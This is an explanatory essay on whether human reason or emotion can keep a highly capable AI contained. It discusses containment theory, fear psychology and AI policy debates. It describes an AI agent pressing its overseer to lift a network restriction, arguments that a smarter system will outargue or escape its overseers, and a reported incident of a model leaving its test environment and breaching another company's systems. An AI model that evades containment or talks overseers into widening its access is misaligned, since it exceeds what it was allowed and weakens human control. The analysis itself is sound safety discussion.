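# Whether human reason, rather than emotion, can keep a highly capable AI under control

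## What containment, control, reason and emotion mean here

People who build or supervise artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much freedom to give it, including which computers it may reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, and when to switch it off. They can decide by weighing evidence and arguments. They can also act on fear of the system, hope for what it will bring, rivalry with other developers, or affection for it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have asked since the 1950s, in various forms, whether reason can keep a highly capable machine under control. The question becomes hard when the system reasons better than its supervisors, because they are relying on an ability in which it surpasses them. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every domain. The capability gap is the distance between a system's abilities and those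 of its supervisors, and it can be wide in one field long before any superintelligence exists.

### Four terms and one example

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that plans toward goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. One example is an agent that looks after a hospital's computer network. It reads error logs, writes repairs and tries them out on test machines.

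Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, regardless of its goals. The hospital contains the agent by giving its machines no internet connection and no password to the live patient records. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard. It treats the machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as an input D and acts on the world according to its output R(D). The machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room fails this test because it blocks useful work along with the harm. Containment in this sense requires predicting harm, so even a barrier depends on somebody's judgement of what to let through.

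Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system. The hospital has control as long as staff can change the agent's instructions, undo its repairs and shut it down without closing the wards. Casper and Mindermann instead use the word to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, and they caution that authors define these terms inconsistently. Staff could monitor the agent and intervene, yet still lack control in the first sense if their interventions had no effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition for emergency planning and adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction.

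Oversight means that a person or body, the overseer, judges what a system does and can approve, refuse or stop it. At the hospital, an engineer reads each repair before it goes onto the live network. Alignment means making a system's own aims match what people want, so that there is less need to restrain it. An aligned agent would leave the patient records alone even if someone forgot to lock them. Casper and Mindermann note that alignment work currently concentrates on behaviour. The hospital can observe the agent's behaviour but not its aims. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a trial is also weaker evidence than it was.

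Containment, control, oversight and alignment can each fail while the others seem to hold. Suppose the agent never leaves its test machines, but the hospital has dismissed everyone who could run the network without it. The agent is still contained, but the hospital is losing control of it because stopping it would leave nobody to run the network. Or suppose the engineer signs off on every repair without reading it. Oversight has then failed, but the hospital may not notice for years if the agent happens to be well aligned.

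### Reason and emotion

Reason here means weighing evidence and arguments by stated standards that other people can check. Emotion means felt responses such as fear, hope, rivalry and affection, which direct attention and move people to act. Neither is defined by speed, although people often treat "gut feeling" as both quick and emotional and contrast it with slow, cool thought.

Intuition is a quick judgement whose steps the person cannot report. A radiologist who sees a fracture at a glance has an intuition and may feel no emotion. Fear, by contrast, can last for decades and drive very patient planning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attributes the British admiral Nelson's boldness, which is easily mistaken for temperament, to a realistic appraisal of how little naval experience the continental powers had, drawn from the record of earlier battles.

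Slow thought can be bad reasoning. A committee may spend months assembling grounds for what its members already want. Slow thought can also reason correctly from the wrong standard. Wiener imagined a learning machine that prepares for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices national survival, even if every step from the rules to the policy is correct. He also thought that looking for the best policy at every level of sophistication at once leads only to confusion, so a reasoner has to stop somewhere.

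Reasoning, as defined here, must meet checkable standards, but its conclusion can still be wrong. If the definition also required a correct conclusion, "reason is enough" would be true by definition, because anyone could blame each failure on a lack of real reasoning.

### Who decides, and what relying on reason can mean

Discussions of AI control often use the word "we". In the comments to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a political scientist objected to the word because politics always includes a "them", with partly conflicting values and incomplete information. At least three decision-makers need to be distinguished.

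The individual operator is the engineer at the hospital, who may have only minutes to decide, alone, and whose mood during a night shift may affect the decision. The institution is the hospital, the company that built the agent, or a regulator. It can keep records, require a second signature and divide a judgement among people in different moods, though rivalry with other institutions can affect all of them at once. The public decides through votes, purchases and protest. It has little direct knowledge of the technical facts, but it determines what institutions are allowed to do.

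Good reasoning by one of these deciders does not guarantee it in the others, and each faces different obstacles. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Staying calm does not resolve this dilemma, because evidence arrives more slowly than new capabilities. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view *Superintelligence 13* summarises, argues that it matters more for AIs to live under the institutions that keep peace among people than to have the right values. He argues that these institutions are also the main reason people trust their neighbours.

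"Rely on reason" is ambiguous as well. It can express any of these claims:

- **Necessity:** people will not keep control of a highly capable AI without organised reasoning, whatever else they also need.
- **Sufficiency:** if people reason well, they will keep control, with no further need of fear, luck or goodwill in the system.
- **Comparative advantage:** reason does better than the other guides available, even if it often fails.

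The claims that reason is sufficient for control, that it is necessary, and that it works better than emotion each need different evidence. One clear case in which careful people reasoned well and still lost control would disprove that reason is sufficient, but not the other two claims. A case in which fear alone kept people safe would count against the claim that reason is necessary. Showing that reason works better requires comparing it with emotion, not just listing emotion's failures. Much of the optimism about reason rests on evidence that it works better than emotion, while the worry about highly capable systems is about whether reason is sufficient.

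### A request in the night

One night the agent sends the engineer on duty a request to lift the restriction on the live network for an hour. Its argument is good. A flaw in the records software is exposing patients' data, the repair has worked on every test machine, and waiting until morning would prolong the exposure. She checks every point she can and finds no mistake, but she still feels uneasy and cannot say why.

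Her unease is not yet a reason, because she cannot state a standard that a colleague could apply. She cannot tell by introspection whether it is an emotion, such as fear of blame, or an intuition. If it is an intuition, she may have recognised that the request resembles one that went badly years ago, without recalling the case.

Her failure to find a mistake doesn't prove that a request is sound either, and how much it counts depends on the capability gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 such requests are unsound and that she would catch the mistake in only 20 of those. Then 980 requests pass her review and 80 of them are unsound, which is about 8 percent, compared with 10 percent before the review. If she could catch 95 of the 100, the figure would fall to about half a percent. Now suppose she catches only 20, but feels uneasy about 60 percent of the unsound requests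 that pass and 20 percent of the sound ones. Of the 228 requests that pass and leave her uneasy, 48 are unsound, or 21 percent. With these numbers, her unease is better evidence about a request than her careful review, even if she cannot explain it.

An engineer who is uneasy about everything would learn nothing from her unease. To find out whether an engineer's unease is informative, the hospital would need a record of when she felt uneasy and what happened afterward. Anyone who keeps such a record is reasoning about a feeling in a way that others can check. Relying on reason therefore means treating a feeling as evidence of uncertain quality and finding out how good it is, rather than ignoring it.

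The hospital can also adopt a rule in advance that nobody opens the live network without two signatures. The engineer can then refuse without having to win an argument against the agent, because she has reasons to follow the rule even when she can't answer the request. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that reason is insufficient for a lone operator than that it is insufficient for an institution. However, if the request is sound, the rule leaves patients' data exposed until a second person arrives.

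### Two opposed arguments

The case for reason, which can go by the name of the correction argument, runs as follows.

1. Keeping a highly capable AI under control takes judgements about unfamiliar dangers, some of which leave no room for learning by trial and error.
2. Feelings such as fear, hope and attachment distort those judgements, because they respond to things other than the size and likelihood of the danger.
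3. Organised reasoning, with written standards, records and independent checks, detects such distortions and corrects them.
4. People who want to keep control should therefore let organised reasoning decide.

Premise 2 is a psychological claim that may hold only for some feelings and some decision-makers. The engineer's unease suggests an exception. Premise 3 assumes, without stating it, that corrections come before the damage, since they help only then. Even if every premise is granted, the argument supports only the claim that reason is better than emotion at keeping the AI under control. Concluding that reason is enough requires the further premise that the errors left after correction are small enough to survive.

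Those who doubt that human reason can do the job make the better-reasoner argument.

1. Overseers who decide by reasons do whatever the best reasons in front of them support.
2. Across a large enough capability gap, a system can produce reasons that its overseers cannot answer, for a wide range of courses of action.
3. The system may favour a course that the overseers ought to refuse.
4. Overseers who decide by reasons will therefore, sooner or later, approve something they ought to refuse.

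The argument depends heavily on what "best" means in premise 1. If it means soundest, overseers are right to follow the best reasons, and a well-aligned system that outargued them would be helping them. The danger comes from reasons that only look soundest to people who cannot tell the difference. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where overseers cannot verify an answer (check it, as distinct from finding it). Premise 1 is also open to challenge because it assumes that overseers must judge every argument on its merits when it arrives, and the two-signature rule shows how they can decline to do so. Experiments are needed to find out how easily overseers give way to argument in practice.

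The conclusions of the correction argument and the better-reasoner argument could both be true, because the first compares human reason with human feeling and the second compares it with the machine's reason. In that case, reason would be the best guide people have, but they would still lose control of the machine.

### From Turing to Bostrom

One of the earliest statements of the problem covers both control and emotion. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he expected that people would still feel humbled and anxious. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good foresaw machines that design better machines,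 leading either to Utopia or to human extermination. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, an approach now called alignment.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in 1960 that an off switch might not be enough to control a machine. He rejected the common belief that machines can do nothing original and that people can therefore intervene at any moment. After 10 to 20 hours of play, programs that learned checkers could already beat the people who wrote them. Because machines act so fast, he argued, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, too late for their criticism to have any effect. The power to stop a machine is useless to people who do not know when to use it. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia,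 who has sound muscles but cannot stand because the body sends no information about its position.

Wiener also gave an early version of the better-reasoner argument. Slaveholders want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. The comparison assumes that the slave has wishes of his own, and whether a machine would have such wishes is the question that alignment addresses. Wiener advised people to be quite sure, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one they really desire.

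*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then stay in control by taking advice from the machine they are controlling, so they would need some way of knowing that the advice was honest.

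The engineer Eric Drexler proposed holding superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), rejects both methods. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because people who think far more slowly than the machine they confine will eventually take advice that frees it. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and that competition would favour unrestricted ones. He didn't expect emotion to help either, writing that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the technology, because the competitive advantage is so compelling. This is an argument about incentives, and he gave no evidence of how frightened governments behave.

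Bostrom gave the field its standard division in 2014. He described control as a principal-agent problem, the kind that arises when one party needs another to act in its interests, and he sorted the remedies into two classes, which Alfonseca and colleagues tabulate. Capability control limits what the system can do:

- boxing, which restricts its contact with the world
- stunting, which gives it inferior hardware or data
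- tripwires, which shut it down if it becomes too dangerous
- incentives, which make it depend on rewards that people control

Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, for example by programming ethical principles into it or teaching it to stay within certain constraints. Boxing, stunting and tripwires are forms of containment, and motivation selection corresponds to alignment. Incentives fit these categories less neatly because they change which actions benefit the system without changing its abilities or aims. According to a summary of Bostrom's argument published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, people must have either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage over them.

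*Superintelligence 13* records early disagreement about how well AI could be controlled. Its compiler suspected that capability control, like slowing down research, mostly delays the problem until a less careful developer builds an unrestricted system. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had dismissed containment too quickly and given too little attention to ways of cutting the power by hand, at the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to go on correcting AIs whose decisions people disliked, because as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. But the record of weaker systems is weak evidence of what would happen with a wide capability gap between an AI and the people controlling it.

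In 2026 AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, still finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and recommends continued monitoring as autonomy grows. But control has become a practical question because leading developers now use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

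## Whether fear helps or distorts judgement about AI danger

The correction argument assumes that feelings such as fear distort people's judgement of danger. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly on hazards such as nuclear waste, contaminated water and electric shocks. They have found that frightened people pay little attention to how likely a disaster is, but also that people neglect serious dangers they cannot picture. A lack of fear can therefore mislead people too.

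### How feelings enter a judgement of risk

Economists traditionally describe a risky choice as a calculation in which a person puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. Feelings at the moment of choice play no part. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often take a shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which they let affect guide their judgement of a thing's risks and benefits. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a rapid sense that something is good or bad, which a person can have without being aware of it.

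The shortcut affects how people rate technologies. People who think a technology is very beneficial tend to rate its risks as low, and those who see little benefit tend to rate its risks as high, although a powerful medicine can be both very useful and very dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues found that this pattern grew stronger when people judged under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. If people judge AI in the same way, someone who enjoys using a chatbot will tend to think the technology is safe without having learned anything about its safety.

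*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people evaluate risks by both thinking and feeling. Their thinking responds mainly to how likely and how bad an outcome is, while their feelings also respond to how vivid and immediate it is and to their mood at the time. The two evaluations usually agree, but when they conflict, feeling often determines what people do. Many people are terrified of flying even though they know a crash is very unlikely, and a driver who skids on ice may slam on the brakes instead of steering into the skid.

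The most damaging effect of fear is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect in *Probability Neglect* (2002). People in the grip of a strong emotion concentrate on the bad outcome and hardly consider its likelihood. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. Multiplying the probability by 99 therefore raised the median amount 18-fold for the loss of money but by less than half for the shock. Nobody faced a shock or paid anything, so the experiment measures what people say they would do.

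Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average offer from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the same tenfold rise increased the average offer from $133 to $241. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

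He also reviews work by Peter Sandman and colleagues, who compared nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that provokes little. Outrage affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk. Showing people how the danger compared with ordinary background risks reduced this only to roughly 2,000-fold.

Fear does not explain all of this insensitivity to probability. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people who were given no frightening description offered to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Most people cannot intuitively judge such small probabilities, even when calm.

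### Equal dread, unequal danger

Suppose a region faces three dangers, each of which would kill 1,000 people. The northern dam has a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing this year, and the southern dam has a 10 percent chance. Residents have all seen film of a flooded valley, and they dread both collapses equally. The third danger is a fault in the AI system that directs the region's ambulances and power supply. It also has a 10 percent chance of happening this year, but residents can't picture it and don't dread it. The government has $100 million to spend on prevention.

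| Danger | Chance this year | Expected deaths | Budget if money follows dread | Budget if money follows expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern dam | 0.1% | 1 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Southern dam | 10% | 100 | $50 million | $49.75 million |
| AI system | 10% | 100 | $0 | $49.75 million |

Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by 1,000. If spending works about equally well against each danger, a sensible rule of thumb is to divide the money in proportion to expected deaths. By that rule, dividing it according to dread gives the northern dam 100 times too much and leaves the AI system with nothing. The southern dam gets the right amount only by luck.

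Calming the public would not solve the problem. If the budget shrank along with the fear, the southern dam would lose money it needs, and the AI system would still get none. Frightening people more about dams would not help either. The region needs to tie its spending to something other than fear, or make people fear each danger in proportion to its size.

Superintelligence may resemble the third danger for most people. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people dread a hazard more when it seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and that they also judge hazards by how new, unobservable or slow to do harm they are. In theory, a machine beyond human control fits both descriptions. Yet *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, an online forum post, compares arguments about superintelligence to an odourless gas, which people fail to avoid because they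 cannot smell it. The post quotes the writer Sam Harris, who worried that he could not summon the right emotional response.

Polls fit this picture to some extent. A 2024 YouGov poll found that 39 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, but public protest had remained very small, according to a winter 2025 essay in New Humanist. The essay suggests a different reason why so few people protest, which is that they hesitate to oppose a machine that might cure a relative's cancer.

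### A card game about gut feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known argument that people decide badly without emotion. His somatic marker hypothesis holds that experience attaches bodily feelings to the outcomes a person expects. When the person considers an option that has gone badly before, the feeling returns as a warning, sometimes unnoticed. Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the game's design in full.

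A player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player cannot foresee. Ten cards from A or B bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this.

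In 1997 the researchers measured how much players sweated before each choice, and stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the players knew. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, A and B, and to sweat before choosing from them, while they still could not say that anything was wrong. By about card 50 all ten had a hunch that those decks were riskier. By card 80 seven could explain the winning strategy, according to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997), and the three who never could still chose well.

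Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps link emotions to decisions, did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing badly. Some did so even after working out which decks were bad.

The claim that players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that vague questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" had missed much of what players knew. They repeated the experiment with 20 students who answered the original questions and 20 who rated each deck, estimated its returns and named the one they would choose for the rest of the game. Each time the game paused for questions, starting at card 20, most of the students who answered the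 detailed questions knew which decks had been paying best. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choice of cards did.

Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so a bodily signal might still have come before players knew which decks were good. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both sweating and knowledge in 32 players. Most players knew enough to choose well by about card 40, and before then their sweating had not differed between good and bad decks. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled the research on healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success in the game, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in players' success. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and the researchers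 suspected that journals had favoured positive results.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis never required players to be ignorant, only that emotional signals help people act well, whatever they consciously know. Its best support is still the patients who understood the game and lost anyway. Maia and McClelland suggest that these patients may instead have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. But both sides accept that people can know the better option and still not choose it. So the research gives more support to the idea that feeling moves people to act on a danger than to the idea that people feel a danger before they consciously recognise it.

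Players in the game learned from repeated wins and losses. The hospital engineer who has handled hundreds of requests has had similar training, so her unease could be informative. Nobody has had repeated experience of losing control of a superintelligence, so neither dread nor calm about that prospect comes from practice. Experience can also mislead. Maia and McClelland point out that the game's cards are arranged so that the $100 decks look best early on. Similarly, if an AI system brought steady benefits and failed rarely but severely, people would feel comfortable with it until the first large loss.

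Emotion can also hinder learning. In *Performance Under Stress* (2018), an experiment with the same game, players under stress did not learn enough about the decks to guide their choices, while calmer players did. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients who lack normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks.

### Jonas, Roeser and Sunstein

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how much authority fear should have. The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave it a leading role in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that modern technology has such large and lasting effects that people's power to act exceeds their ability to predict the results. He also thought that people recognise an evil more easily than they agree on a good, so imagining what could go wrong shows them what they need to protect. He concluded that when forecasts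 conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast, because nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence.

Jonas recognised that distant harms to future people frighten hardly anyone, and he described two duties. People must first work out the long-range effects of a technology, and then summon a feeling that suits what they have found. This fear depends on reasoning, so Jonas did not mean that people should obey whatever fear they happen to have. In the example of the two dams and the AI system, he would ask residents to study the AI system until it worried them.

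The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that emotions such as sympathy and indignation can reveal moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, including whether the people in danger agreed to it and whether somebody else benefits. People may feel indignant when a few companies expose everyone to a danger for their own profit, even if the danger is small. In Roeser's view, that indignation is a moral judgement and not a mistake about probability. She accepts that emotions can be biased, but she thinks people can examine and correct them, partly by using other emotions.

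Sunstein wants regulators to consider the probability of harm as well as its size, and to compare a rule's benefits with its costs. He grants that people care about unfair or especially painful risks for good reasons, which concedes a good deal to Roeser. But he doubts that such values explain most disagreements between experts and the public. When people fear sharks far more than experts do, he thinks it is usually because they neglect the odds. He also counts fear as a harm, so a safeguard that mainly relieves fear may be worth its cost if the public stays frightened whatever officials say.

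One way to decide between Roeser and Sunstein is to ask whether a person can state what the feeling is about in terms others can check. Indignation that nobody consulted the people at risk passes this test, because anyone can find out whether they were consulted. A cost-benefit study can include the complaint once someone has stated it, although people might not have raised it without the indignation. A general dread of machines does not pass unless the person who feels it can say what the machine might do and why.

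Jonas and Sunstein differ less than they seem to. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He allows that under uncertainty it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The dispute therefore depends on whether advanced AI is a case of risk or of uncertainty. New Humanist collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: a median of 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI experts, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and well below 1 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. These estimates vary widely, though they refer to somewhat different outcomes and periods. If a precaution fully prevents a catastrophe and costs 5 percent of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth buying when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent but not when it is 1 percent. With estimates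 this far apart, the result of a cost-benefit study depends mostly on whose estimate it uses.

Considering the worst case does not settle what to do, because every option has a worst case. Stopping AI development, for example, could leave people without a vaccine in a later pandemic. Jonas ranks survival above improvement, so he can answer this objection if AI's benefits are only improvements, but his answer is weaker if AI might also prevent extinction.

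### The dispute over fear in AI policy

Several writers describe the fear of superintelligence as a panic. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI's social impact at Stanford University, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that terrifying fantasies risk "drowning out the more sober public deliberation that the technology deserves". Newport (2026) says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

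New Humanist focuses more on the harm frightened governments might do. It argues that some campaigners treat preventing extinction as a sacred value, which they will not weigh against anything else. Panicked legislators may then pass hasty laws that outlast the panic, and democracies may resort to emergency powers.

Calling a fear a panic implies that it exceeds the danger, which the psychology of fear cannot establish. If frightened people neglect probability, the strength of their fear does not show how large the danger is. Kaplan's argument therefore depends on his technical claims that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and that self-improvement always reaches a limit. He discusses an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model from the AI company OpenAI left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. He finds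 it reassuring that the model only completed its assigned task. But containment has to hold regardless of a system's goals, and here it failed even though the model did not rebel. A limit on self-improvement would help only if it lay below the level at which people lose control.

Kaplan also asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see how much more plausible the claim sounds. AI may well help against pandemics or asteroids, and any comparison of total risk should include that help. But these benefits do not make a loss of control less likely, even though the affect heuristic predicts that people will feel they do.

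In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether frightening stories about AI crowd out other concerns. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present social harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. This is evidence against crowding out among ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is scarce and one bill can displace another. The experiments also measured people's concerns, not the quality of the policies they would choose.

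By contrast, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) draws on Jonas to argue that fear leads people to build safeguards. It credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with winning public support for arms control, and cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a ban brought about by scientific concern and international pressure. The paper is about people's use of autonomous weapons and sets aside the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, also sees a use for fear, because a vivid example of disaster can lead people to protect themselves against a danger they would otherwise ignore.

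These historical cases are suggestive, but the writers selected successes, and a fair test would also count the times when people were afraid and nothing followed. New Humanist describes one such case from 2024, when about four in five Americans supported a Californian bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes from advanced AI, but heavy industry lobbying helped defeat it. Fear can also produce the wrong safeguard. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an "action bias", a tendency to overreact to frightening but unlikely dangers, which grows stronger when officials can expect credit for responding. An official who wants credit needs a measure that people will notice, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

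Some critics of fear support regulation. Kaplan wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, Newport calls for intervention against the leading developers, and New Humanist argues for laws that are open to challenge and easy to reverse. Kaplan's main disagreement with those who fear AI is over whether to ban superintelligence outright.

### When fear leads to action

The communication researcher Kim Witte explained in 1992 why the same warning leads some people to act and others not to. According to her extended parallel process model, people who hear a warning first judge whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it isn't, they ignore the warning. If they become frightened, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out. They try to control the danger if they believe both, and otherwise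 try to control their fear by denying the problem, avoiding the subject or resenting the messenger.

Warnings about superintelligence can easily fall into the second pattern. A message that AI may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to stop it presents the greatest possible threat and offers no way to respond. One reader of the forum post calling for a more frightening picture of superintelligence reacted as Witte would expect, preferring to keep some intellectual distance if the appropriate emotion was depression. Officials may behave similarly if they believe in the danger but doubt that any regulator could reduce it.

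Research on other dangers supports half of Witte's model. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. As Witte had predicted, messages worked better when they told people that an effective response existed, but messages without that assurance did not backfire on average. Much of this research concerned health, where a frightened person can get a vaccination or stop smoking. Hardly anyone acting alone can reduce the danger from AI, so whether a response will work depends on whether institutions act. That gives campaigners a practical reason to propose a specific safeguard with every warning, and governments a reason to show that their existing safeguards are working.

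### Hope, excitement and rivalry

Other emotions in AI policy can make people disregard probability as thoroughly as fear does. Sunstein quotes a shop manager who bought a lottery ticket at odds of one in 76 million: "It's just a number. I'll win." People who picture cured diseases and limitless wealth may likewise ignore the odds of reaching them. New Humanist observes that some AI leaders seem sure that their own superintelligence would save humanity and that a rival's would destroy it. At most one company's leaders could be right about both.

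Newport thinks this excitement is more dangerous than the machines. He argues that developers who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do, and he blames that attitude for the Hugging Face incident. He relies partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he concedes that commercial pressure may also have contributed.

A good mood can also make people more cautious. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments by Alice Isen and colleagues in which people put in a good mood by a small gift thought they were more likely to win a gamble but were much less willing to take it. Isen thought they did not want to spoil their mood by losing. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and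 took more risks. A government that comes to see AI as a contest with an enemy may therefore take more risks, even if it began by fearing the technology.

Kritski and Almeida describe a contest between the United States and China to develop advanced AI. Both governments recognise the dangers, but neither will slow down, because each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. Kritski and Almeida argue that calling the situation a race increases the dangers both sides want to avoid. But the refusal to slow down need not be emotional, since a calm government might also press on if it expected its rival to do so. This is why Vinge thought competition would overcome even deadly fear.

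Offering a government a mutual slowdown that each side could verify would help to show whether it fears falling behind or wants to win. If it were only worried about falling behind, it would have good reason to accept, since the offer removes that worry. A government that wanted to win would refuse, and better information about the danger might not change its mind.

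## The argument that a system able to outthink its overseers cannot be contained

Winning a race to superintelligence would do a government little good if nobody could contain what it had built. Some researchers argue that nobody could, however calm and careful the overseers were. Set out in premises, their capability argument is this:

1. The system plans, and finds flaws in machines and procedures, better than people do.
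2. People design and run its containment.
3. The system's aims conflict with theirs.
4. People must act on what the system produces, or it is not worth having.
5. Its containment will therefore fail eventually.

Containment can fail even if no overseer gives in to a clever request. The system might find a mistake in the barrier, or its users might carry out a plan whose purpose they do not understand. But a barrier that eventually fails may still be enough if it holds for 50 years and people use that time to align the system.

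### Ability beyond the human level

The best-known defenders of the argument work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. The institute's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods.

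MIRI's evidence about ability comes partly from games. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human play and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow so easily, because the birth canal limits their size.

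Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won. Few real-world plans can be practiced this way. Finding flaws in software comes closer, because a system can quickly test whether a suspected flaw is real, and new models have already multiplied the number of flaws found in some critical programs. The premise about ability is therefore strong for software barriers but weaker for plans that depend on how particular people will behave over months, because feedback is slow and the system may get only one try.

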